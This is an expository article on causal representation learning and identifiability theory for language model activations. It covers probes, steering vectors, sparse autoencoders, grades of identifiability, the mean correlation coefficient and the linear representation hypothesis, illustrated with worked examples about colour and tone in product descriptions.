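# Identifiable causal representation learning for language model activations: what the guarantees require and what they deliver

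## Background: activations, concepts and causal representation learning

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden variables from data, along with any influence those variables have on one another. Hidden variables are unmeasured quantities that help produce the data, such as the position of an object in a photograph. The field's theorems state conditions under which the recovery has only one answer. Since about 2024, researchers have applied these theorems to large language models, where the data are the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes text, and the hidden variables are concepts such as sentiment or topic. For example, an engineer who finds a direction in those vectors that correlates with politeness would want to know whether it represents politeness alone or a blend of politeness and whatever usually comes with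 it.

### What a language model computes at each layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that turns each token into a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the revision as repeated addition. With $z_\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

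$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z'_\ell).$$

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any layer equals the initial one plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, written z, is the vector at one layer and one token, and most of the theory concerns activations from the residual stream.

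There is little reason to expect an individual coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. No operation acts on the coordinates one at a time, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Inside the MLPs, a nonlinear function does act on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes those axes from other directions, but even there single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

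### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property of the text from z. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting a correlated property instead. Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe may rely on word frequency. Because a flexible enough classifier can fit noise, researchers often train another probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

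Steering edits the activation while the model runs. The researcher adds a vector v at some strength α, replacing z with z + αv, and watches how the output changes. The vector is usually a difference of means, the average activation over texts that show the desired behaviour minus the average over texts that do not. A vector built from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers can strongly raise or lower the refusal rate. Because steering is an intervention, it gives causal evidence that probing cannot. But the added vector may change several things at once, and a vector that works on one kind of text can fail on another.

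Both tools need somebody to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that. Its encoder turns z into a much longer vector s in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds z as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary, with the entries of s as the weights. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z - \hat z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s\rVert_1\right],$$

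where $\hat z$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, which adds up the sizes of the entries of s, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard. Afterwards a person, or another language model, reads the texts that most strongly activate each entry and gives it a name.

### Concepts behind the text

Judging whether such a name is right requires some account of which concepts there were to find. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) use a simple one in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. A list of concept values c produces a text through an unknown process, x = g(c), and the language model turns the text into an activation, z = f(x). The analyst can read x and compute z, but no one can observe c or g.

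Their illustration is a pair of product descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". A simpler version uses three concepts (colour, shape and tone). The descriptions "pretty pink round frame" and "ugly grey round frame" share a shape but differ in colour and tone. The analyst has only the two strings and their two vectors, and can't tell from the vectors which part of the difference between them comes from colour and which from tone.

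This picture is an idealisation. No copywriter fills in a list of numbers before writing, and it is not obvious that a text has one true list of concepts behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from an overlapping team, concedes that interpretability has no true concept labels to check against. It suggests asking instead which concepts an analyst can tell apart given the available variation. For example, if every pink product in a catalogue has a warm description and every grey one a cold description, no analysis of that catalogue alone can separate colour from tone, however large the catalogue is.

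### From independent components to causal variables

The difficulty is much older than language models. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace it to factor analysis, a classical statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors: x = Bc plus noise, where the matrix B says how much each factor contributes to each measurement. Suppose the factors are independent and each follows the standard normal (Gaussian) bell curve. Then for any rotation P,

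$$Bc = (BP)(P^\top c),$$

and the rotated factors $P^\top c$ have exactly the same distribution as the original ones. Both explanations fit equally well, with any amount of data. If the true factors are colour and tone, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with "colour plus tone" and "colour minus tone" (up to scale), and the statistics offer no ground for preferring either pair.

Independent component analysis, which Pierre Comon formalized in 1994, resolves the rotational ambiguity by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. Rotating independent non-Gaussian factors generally produces variables that depend on one another, so requiring independence identifies the original axes. Without noise, B is then unique up to the order and scale of its columns. The ambiguity returns if even two factors are Gaussian.

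It also depends on the mixing being linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough if the unknown map from factors to data may be nonlinear. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) states that infinitely many solutions then reproduce the observed data while leaving the true factors mixed together. The same problem arises in deep learning research on disentanglement, which tries to train networks whose internal coordinates each track one factor of variation, such as the size or colour of an object in an image. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that unsupervised training cannot guarantee this without further assumptions. According to Moran and Aragam, one can solve the problem either by restricting the form of the model or by using richer data, gathered under several different conditions.

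Much of the work on disentanglement had assumed that the factors are independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) argued that this is often undesirable. Forks and knives tend to appear in the same pictures, yet a good representation of a dinner table should still keep them as separate entities. The paper set the field's programme, "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations", and treated independent factors as the special case in which no variable influences another. It also noted that when a finger moves and a cube falls over, many pixels change but only two causal variables do, the positions of the finger and the cube. A learning method can therefore search for variables in which changes are few, as they should be in the right ones.

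What makes a variable causal, in this usage? Partly that somebody could intervene on it. Joshi and colleagues, in the position paper, put it in terms of imagination: people can imagine changing the tone of a description and leaving the rest alone, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph, or one letter of a text, is rarely a meaningful act. The other part is that the variables may influence one another. Suppose the copywriters at some shop warm to pink products, so that

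$$c_{\text{tone}} = 0.8\, c_{\text{colour}} + \nu,$$

where ν stands for everything else that affects tone. Colour and tone are then correlated across the catalogue, and correlation has no direction. Interventions do. If an editor rewrites every description in the same flat tone, the equation for tone gives way to a constant and the products keep their colours. If instead the shop starts making its grey frames in pink, the equation still holds and the descriptions grow warmer. The rule behind both cases is that an intervention replaces the equation of the variable it targets and leaves the other equations as they were.

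Causal representation learning aims to recover both the variables and the causal arrows between them. Moran and Aragam stress that uniqueness of one does not imply uniqueness of the other. The arrows here run between concepts in the process that produces the text. Whether the later layers of a language model use a concept is a separate causal question.

### How the question reached language models

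A model can predict text very well even if nobody can say what its internal variables represent, and the usual tools do not solve this problem by themselves. For example, consider an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty. If we insert any invertible map after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder, the code changes but the reconstruction and the training loss stay the same. As Joshi and colleagues note in the position paper, a coordinate that tracked speech and another that tracked music may both become mixtures of the two.

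The sparsity penalty of an SAE rules out many remixes, because blending two rarely active coordinates usually leaves more nonzero entries, but it does not necessarily rule out all of them. The position paper observes that several sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the objective, so a low loss is weak evidence that any one of them matches the concepts. Sparsity can even make the match worse. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs in which an entry for "starts with S" is inactive on the word "short", because a second entry, specific to that word, has absorbed part of the first entry's direction.

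Repeated training runs suggest that the worry matters in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 vectors on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. The learned features also depended on the seed across several layers, three models and two datasets. They depended more on the seed in TopK SAEs, a popular variant that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries.

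That figure probably overstates the problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance that a feature similar to a given one would reappear in an independent run. They found that the stable features account for most of what matters for reconstructing activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, though each run divides them into features differently. In a synthetic setting with known true features, the SAEs could recover such a subspace without recovering the separate features inside it. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis, confined to a small part of the activation space.

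Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a direction represents a single concept. In the catalogue where pink always goes with warm, every run could find the same direction, and that direction would still be a blend of pink and warm.

Labels help, though less than one might hope. Suppose that activations are a weighted sum of concept values, z = Ac, with one column of A for each concept, and that a researcher wants a steering vector for warm tone. Say 70% of the warm descriptions concern pink products and 30% of the cold ones do, with shapes evenly spread. Code warm and pink as 1, cold and grey as 0. The difference of means then comes to

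$$v = a_{\text{tone}} + 0.4\, a_{\text{colour}},$$

where each a is the column of A for that concept. Adding v to the activation of a cold description of a grey frame makes it warmer and also somewhat pinker. The labels were all correct. The fault lies in how colour and tone occur together in the sample, and more data of the same kind would only estimate the same blend more precisely.

Causal representation learning already had theorems about when data do and do not allow this kind of separation. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) took what they call a first step towards connecting the field with the study of large pretrained models. They proved that a chosen set of concepts can be recovered from datasets selected for those concepts, without trying to recover everything behind the data. In 2025, Joshi and colleagues introduced the sparse shift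 autoencoder, which learns from the differences between the activations of paired texts. Their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proves that, under stated conditions, the concepts that vary across the pairs can be recovered individually.

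## What "identifiable" means, and up to which changes

Recovering each concept individually is the strongest of several grades of recovery, all of which rest on one definition. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) states it for activations. In this framework, an explanation consists of a probability distribution over the concepts c and a mixing function that turns concept values into an activation z. Together they imply a distribution over activations, which is all that an analyst without labels can observe. The analyst's assumptions determine which explanations are permitted, for example only those with independent concepts mixed by a matrix. The class of permitted explanations is identifiable up to a stated set of changes if any two members that imply the same distribution over activations differ only by one of those changes.

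Identifiability therefore depends on the class of models as much as on the data. Widening the class adds candidate models, so the same activations may determine less. The definition also assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of activations exactly, as if from unlimited data. Even when a class is identifiable, someone still has to find an algorithm that can estimate the model from a finite sample.

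### From linear recovery to separate concepts

Suppose that activations are linear in concepts, z = Ac. For any invertible matrix L,

$$z = Ac = (AL)(L^{-1}c),$$

so the matrix AL, with concept values $L^{-1}c$, reproduces every activation. The grades of identifiability differ in which matrices L the evidence leaves open. In their position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) pair each grade with a task for which they regard it as the minimum.

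| Grade | What L may still do | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Blend any concepts with any others | Binary classification |
| Blockwise | Blend concepts within a group, but not across groups | Steering |
| Permutation-scaling | Reorder concepts and multiply each by a nonzero number | Knowledge editing |

Their terms are slightly more general. For classification they use "affine", which also allows a constant shift. For editing they use "elementwise", which allows each concept to be transformed by its own invertible function. If the maps are linear, elementwise recovery means recovery up to reordering and scaling.

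It is easy to check that the weakest grade is enough for classification. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·c and compares it with a threshold. On the rival's values, the weights $L^\top w$ give

$$(L^\top w)\cdot(L^{-1}c) = w\cdot c,$$

so every text gets the same label as before. A probe can't do better or worse because somebody has remixed the concepts.

Steering is different. Let c₁ be colour and c₂ tone in the catalogue of product descriptions, and let A have columns (1,0) and (1,1). A text with c = (3,1) then has the activation 3(1,0) + 1(1,1) = (4,1). Now take

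$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AL = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix}c_1-c_2\\c_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rival's values for the same text are (2,1), and 2(1,0) + 1(2,1) is again (4,1). The two reconstructions match for every text, so both have zero error. An engineer who relies on the rival and wants a warmer tone would add its second column, (2,1), which moves the activation to (6,2). In terms of the true concepts, (6,2) is 4(1,0) + 2(1,1), so tone rises from 1 to 2, as intended, but colour also rises from 3 to 4.

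The mistake would not show up in the rival's own coordinates, where only the second value changes. That value equals the true tone, c₂, on every text, so the rival detects tone perfectly, but its steering vector for tone also changes colour. Detecting a concept uses a row of the inverse map and steering it uses a column of the matrix, and linear identifiability does not guarantee that either is free of mixing. Joshi and colleagues prove linear identifiability for their sparse shift autoencoder without its sparsity constraint, and need the constraint to prove a stronger guarantee.

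Whether blockwise recovery is enough for steering depends on the target. If colour and tone form one group and shape another, a blockwise guarantee ensures that a vector from the colour-tone group leaves shape alone. That is enough for someone who wants to shift the general appeal of a description and doesn't mind how much of the change comes from colour and how much from tone. Someone who wants warmer text about equally grey frames needs the two concepts separated. The position paper describes steering as a task that may benefit from blockwise recovery when related concepts share a subspace, and lists the weakest sufficient grade as an open question. Blockwise recovery is less likely to be enough for knowledge editing, which should change one fact or attribute in a model and leave the others as they were.

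### Why unlabelled activations are not enough

How much of this can an analyst get from activations alone? Factor analysis, as the background explained, cannot tell independent standard Gaussian factors from rotated ones. With two concepts, the reason is visible in their joint density,

$$p(c_1,c_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(c_1^2+c_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance of the point (c₁, c₂) from the origin. A rotation R changes neither distances nor areas, so the rotated concepts c′ = Rc have the same density, and that density is again a product of two standard Gaussians. The rotated concepts are therefore independent too, and together with the matrix $AR^\top$ they form a rival that satisfies every assumption made about the original. There is one such rival for each angle. Apart from turns by multiples of 90 degrees, which at most swap the concepts and flip signs, each of them blends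 colour with tone.

With other distributions, a rotation can be detected. Suppose each concept is uniform between −1 and 1, so that the possible pairs fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, the first coordinate is at its largest and the second must be zero, so the two coordinates are no longer independent, and the analyst can reject this explanation. Checking for correlation would not be enough, because the rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated.

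Nonlinear mixing closes this escape, because the rotation trick then works for any pair of independent concepts with continuous distributions. Write F₁ and F₂ for their cumulative distribution functions (F₁(c₁) is the probability of a value below c₁) and Φ for that of the standard Gaussian. Then:

1. Stretch each concept separately into a Gaussian one, $u_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(c_i))$.
2. Rotate the pair (u₁, u₂) by any angle to get (u′₁, u′₂).
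3. Undo the stretching, $c'_i = F_i^{-1}(\Phi(u'_i))$.

The new concepts have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, although each new concept depends on both old ones. A nonlinear mixing function can undo the three steps and then produce the same activations as before.

The two impossibility results from the background hold for any number of concepts. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that if the mixing function can be any nonlinear map, one can always construct independent components from the data in more than one way. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any joint density under which the concepts are independent, infinitely many invertible maps entangle every concept with every other without changing the distribution.

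### Which rivals survive a set of assumptions

Identifiability proofs used to need a fresh argument for each set of assumptions. The main theorem of Squires and Ravikumar, which extends earlier work by Xi and Bloem-Reddy, reduces much of the work to comparing two sets. Let τ be a transformation that carries the true concept values to those of a rival, c′ = τ(c). The rival belongs to the class only if τ passes two checks:

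- **Concepts:** τ(c) must have a distribution that the assumptions about concepts permit.
- **Mixing:** undoing τ and then applying the original mixing function must amount to a mixing function that the assumptions permit.

The remaining alternatives are the transformations that belong to both sets. If all of them are harmless, such as reorderings and rescalings, the class is identifiable up to those changes.

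The reason is fairly simple when there is no noise and the mixing function never maps two concept values to the same activation. Each activation then has exactly one concept value under the true explanation and one under the rival. Pairing these values gives τ, which passes both checks because both explanations belong to the class. Conversely, any τ that passes both checks for a given explanation produces a real rival with the same activations.

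Noise can make different explanations fit the same data. Suppose that an observed feature takes the value u half of the time and v the other half. The concept behind it may have two equally common values that the feature matches exactly. Or the concept may take its first value three quarters of the time, with noise turning a third of those cases from u into v. Both explanations predict the same even split. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that all explanations share one noise step, and that this step never turns two different distributions into the same one. Adding Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance qualifies. The theorem also requires that the permitted concept distributions cover the whole concept space and agree on which sets of values have probability zero.

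When the mixing is linear and A may be any matrix that maps different concept values to different outputs, the theorem's mixing check allows exactly the invertible matrices L. If we assume only that the concepts have a density that is positive everywhere, the other check rules out none of these. With no further assumptions, the linear representation hypothesis therefore gives linear identifiability.

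If we also assume that the concepts are independent with variance 1, the covariance of Lc, which is $LL^\top$, must equal the identity, so only rotations, reflections and their combinations remain. If the concepts are Gaussian, all of these transformations preserve independence and variance. The two-dimensional argument above is the smallest case. If at most one concept is Gaussian, only reorderings and sign changes remain, by Comon's theorem on independent component analysis. Squires and Ravikumar list only the reorderings, but flipping the sign of a concept also preserves independence and variance.

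The calculation suggests that an extra assumption strengthens the guarantee only if it rules out rivals that the other assumptions allow. The theorem covers unsupervised extraction, and Squires and Ravikumar leave its extension to weak supervision, such as labels and interventions, to future work.

### A true concept, or the same answer twice

All this compares explanations with one another. To conclude that a fitted explanation has found the true concepts, the analyst must also assume that the process behind the data belongs to the class. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, argue that the literature often treats two properties as one. Structural identifiability means that every optimal solution to the training problem matches the true concepts, up to a permitted change. Statistical identifiability means that any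 two optimal solutions match each other. Write f and f′ for the maps from text to representation in two optimal solutions, u for the map from text to true concepts, and h for a permitted change. The conditions are then

$$\text{statistical: } \lVert f - h\circ f'\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{structural: } \lVert h\circ f - u\rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where some h must satisfy the inequality for every pair of solutions, or for every solution. The distance is the largest one over all inputs, ignoring exceptions of probability zero, and ε is a tolerance. Setting it to zero gives exact identifiability.

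Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two solutions that both match the truth must match each other (with a nonzero tolerance, this also requires a limit on how much the permitted changes can stretch errors). The converse is false, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary regression. Suppose y = x² plus noise with mean zero, where x is uniform between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data, every run gives the same line, y = x − 1/6, so the fit is statistically identifiable, but it is not structurally identifiable because the line doesn't match the true curve.

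Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, can also give the same result on every run without separating the concepts. For the matrix A from the steering example, with independent concepts of variance 1, the direction of greatest variance is about (0.85, 0.53). Every run finds this direction, up to sign, but projecting an activation onto it gives 0.85c₁ + 1.38c₂, a mixture of colour and tone.

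Showing that a reproducible answer is also correct requires further assumptions. The theorem that Nelson and colleagues prove for autoencoders assumes independent, non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and a data-generating process that roughly preserves small distances. They concede that the distance condition is hard to test.

Agreement between runs is much easier to measure. Nelson and colleagues took two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and looked for the best map from one model's representations to the other's. The average remaining error, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space, was 0.219 when the map could only permute coordinates, 0.150 when it could rotate, reflect, shift and rescale the whole space, and 0.131 when it could be any linear map. They describe this linear alignment as excellent, which seems generous given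 that the same measure was 0.036 for a pair of masked autoencoders, models that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. The test also only compares one model with another, so it would give the same result if both had mixed colour with tone in the same way.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopt the statistical definition because nobody can evaluate structural recovery without access to the true concepts. They require two training runs to agree, up to order and sign, on both the dictionary and the sparse code of each input. They regard this as a bare minimum, because if two runs learn different concepts, at least one of them is wrong. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different concepts.

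### Scoring recovery with the mean correlation coefficient

When true concept values are available, as in synthetic data or labelled texts, researchers can score structural recovery directly. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For d true concepts c and d learned ones ĉ,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\mathrm{corr}\big(c_i,\hat c_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|,$$

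where π runs over all ways of matching true concepts to learned ones, one to one. The matching makes order irrelevant, correlation ignores scale, and the absolute value ignores sign. The score therefore forgives exactly the changes that permutation-scaling identifiability allows. Putting the values from a second training run in place of the true ones turns it into a measure of statistical identifiability.

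Consider the rival from the steering example on four descriptions, coding pink and warm as 1, grey and cold as 0.

| Description | Colour, c₁ | Tone, c₂ | Rival's first value, c₁ − c₂ | Rival's second value, c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, cold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey, warm | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pink, cold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pink, warm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rival's first value correlates at 0.71 with colour and −0.71 with tone. Its second value correlates at 0 with colour and 1 with tone. Matching the first to colour and the second to tone gives (0.71 + 1)/2, or about 0.85. The opposite matching gives (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35. The MCC is the larger of the two, 0.85.

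This is a high score for a solution that fails at steering. MCC compares values and ignores the columns of the matrix, so the learned value whose vector shifts colour as much as tone still scores a perfect 1. A middling score also doesn't mean that most concepts were recovered cleanly. Rotating two independent concepts of equal variance by 45 degrees mixes them as much as a rotation can, but still gives an MCC of 0.71.

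Comparing columns has a similar weakness. In their work on sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues match the dictionary vectors of two runs and average the absolute cosines of the angles between matched vectors. That average is 0.97 when the true columns are (1,0) and (1,1) and the rival's are (1,0) and (2,1). The rival's tone vector is only 18 degrees from the true one, but it moves colour as far as tone, because the true columns for colour and tone are only 45 degrees apart.

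## Are activations linear in concepts?

The worked examples so far took for granted that an activation is a weighted sum of concept values, z = Ac. Nearly every guarantee for language models starts from this equation, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. It implies that raising a concept by one unit shifts the activation by the same vector, whatever values the other concepts have. In the catalogue of product descriptions, the step from cold to warm should therefore be the same for pink frames and for grey ones:

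$$z_{\text{pink, warm}} - z_{\text{pink, cold}} = z_{\text{grey, warm}} - z_{\text{grey, cold}} = a_{\text{tone}}.$$

A model with one direction for warmth in pink products and another for warmth in grey ones would violate the hypothesis, even if a linear probe could read tone perfectly in both.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers claims of very different strength. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those represented as directions. The equation z = Ac is closer to the strong version, because it covers every concept and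 leaves no part of the activation unexplained. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim for one model, layer, feature and distribution of texts at a time.

### Evidence from probes and word pairs

The evidence is mixed across individual cases. In one example from the survey, a small transformer was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. If you know whose turn it is, you can work out either description from the other. But the colour that counts as "mine" flips with every move, so colour depends on the product of ownership and turn, which is not linear in those two variables. Whether activations are linear in concepts therefore depends on which variables the analyst calls concepts.

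Linear maps also seem to be more common for relations whose two members often appear together in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and co-authors found this tendency in two open models. They found a linear map from the representation of a country to that of its capital, but none from companies to their chief executives.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested 28 contrasts between languages, such as English to French, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B. For each contrast, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, then checked whether the difference for a word pair left out of the average pointed the same way. Most did, though the effect was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. After a rescaling that accounts for correlations between coordinates, the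 average directions for contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, but they acknowledge that the rescaling alone can produce this result in high dimensions. Adding the directions to activations changed token probabilities but gave limited control over the generated text.

### Why models with equal predictions agree up to a matrix

A theorem offers a different kind of support. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models whose last step has the form

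$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here f(x) is the activation after the last layer and g(y) is a learned output vector for the token y. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same dimension d, gives every token the same probability after every text. The proof needs four steps:

1. Divide the probabilities of two tokens a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)$.
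2. The models give equal probabilities, so $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x) = (g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x)$ for every text x.
3. Take d such pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, G and G′. Then $G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x)$.
4. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = M f(x)$ with $M = (G'^\top)^{-1}G^\top$.

The matrix M is the same for every text because G and G′ contain only token vectors. The two networks' representations are therefore related by an invertible linear transformation, even if the networks compute them differently.

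The invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, is met only if there are at least d + 1 tokens whose difference vectors point in d independent directions. Vocabularies are usually large enough, and Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised token vectors satisfy the condition with probability one. The theorem does not cover models whose output distributions are close but not identical.

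When the diversity condition fails, two models can have the same outputs without their activations being linearly related. Suppose activations have three coordinates but all the token differences lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate never affects a prediction, so another model could set it to any function of the text, even a nonlinear one, and produce the same outputs. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem without the diversity condition. Two models have the same output distribution exactly when the parts of their representations that affect predictions are related by an invertible linear map. This holds even if the models have different dimensions.

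Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has certain linear properties, every model with the same output distribution has them too. This result covers only the part of the representation that affects predictions. One such property concerns questions about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear probe on the activation of the text alone can give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would produce after the question. Another property is parallel differences between activations, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest".

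Researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the whole representation, where the theorem does not require them. Marconato and colleagues infer that something else, perhaps the choice of dimension or the training algorithm, selects among the equivalent models. The theorem also does not show that linear properties exist, since it allows for the possibility that none of the equivalent models have them.

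### From agreement between models to concepts

The theorem establishes statistical identifiability, in the sense of the previous section, and does not involve concepts. It therefore does not establish that z = Ac, which is a claim about structure.

One way to relate activations to concepts is to treat the process that produces text as the second model. The four steps would then give z = Mc if the true next-token probabilities were proportional to exp(c·v(y)), where c lists the concept values behind the text and v(y) is some vector for the token y. But there is little reason to expect real text to follow that formula. Marconato and colleagues point out that an exponential is never zero, so models of this form give every sequence some probability, while some sequences never occur in real text.

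Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start instead from an explicit model of text. Concepts are binary, a context fixes some of them and leaves others open, and each token corresponds to one complete combination. "King" and "queen" then differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "man" against "woman". By the first step of the proof above,

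$$\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})\big)\cdot f(x)$$

for all those contexts, so the two difference vectors coincide in the subspace that the contexts span. Linearity follows from matching odds.

The matching-odds condition holds if all the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues call it stringent for language. Their second argument doesn't need this condition and is based on training instead. After a context that establishes a female subject, the model should give "king" almost no probability relative to "queen". This requires a very large inner product between the context vector and the difference of the two token vectors. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem, simplify the loss to an exponential, and hold the context vectors fixed. Under gradient descent, the difference vectors of all such word pairs then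 converge to a single direction. If the context vectors are also trained, from suitable starting values, the difference between the context vectors converges to the same direction.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies, the difference vectors for each concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. In Llama 2 7B, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word-level directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The model of text is also idealized, because it requires every token to reveal the value of every concept, and a word like "of" does not.

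### Log probabilities in place of concept values

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop that requirement. In their model, concepts are discrete, may have any number of values and may influence one another in any way. They generate both the context x and the next token y, which are independent given the concepts. By Bayes' rule, for any combination of concept values c,

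$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(y\mid c) + \log p(c\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Average both sides over the combinations that tend to go with y, using p(c | y) as the weights, and subtract the same equation for a reference token. The left side becomes a difference of token vectors times f(x), as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues. The first term on the right no longer depends on the text, and the second is a weighted sum of the log probabilities log p(c | x). The third is an error. Repeating this for d tokens and inverting the matrix of token differences gives

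$$z = f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i\mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where i runs over all combinations of concept values. The result needs the diversity condition and three assumptions that keep the error small:

- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. The most likely combination has probability 1 − ε, with ε near zero.
- The distribution of concepts given a token, p(c | y), hardly varies among the tokens used in the proof. The variation must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
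- Once the context is known, replacing the next token with the reference token changes the log probability of any combination by at most a small δ.

The second assumption is the hardest to accept. Liu, Gong and colleagues defend it by noting that one token usually reflects only a few concepts, while each concept can lead to many different tokens. But the matrix A consists of these differences between tokens, multiplied by the inverse matrix. An assumption that shrinks the error therefore also shrinks the linear term, and it is not obvious that the error ends up smaller than the linear term.

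If the result holds, it supports a modified hypothesis that activations are linear in the log probabilities of concepts given the text. For an ambiguous description, these log probabilities would lie between those for a clearly warm description and a clearly cold one. Under this hypothesis, if two texts differ in a single binary concept, their activations differ approximately along one direction, which would explain why steering vectors and linear probes work.

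Nobody can observe all the concepts behind real text, so Liu, Gong and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. For each of 27 binary concepts, they computed a direction from the difference in activations between words that differ in that concept, and trained a linear classifier on the same words. Multiplying the 27 directions by the 27 sets of classifier weights should give roughly the identity matrix, which would mean that each classifier responds mainly to its own concept's direction. They found this pattern in Pythia and Llama 2 models, and report consistent results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

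This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a model that violated its assumptions could produce the same pattern. A classifier fitted to a single pair of points has weights parallel to the difference between them, so large diagonal entries are nearly guaranteed when the directions and classifiers come from the same words. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which tends to keep the other entries small.

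### Concept Component Analysis

Even if the theorem is right, A may still mix the concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, try to undo the mixing in *Concept Component Analysis*. They first replace the log probabilities of whole combinations with those of individual concepts, which makes the problem far smaller. Thirty binary concepts have more than a billion combinations but only 60 individual values. This requires a stronger assumption, that the context alone almost determines every concept.

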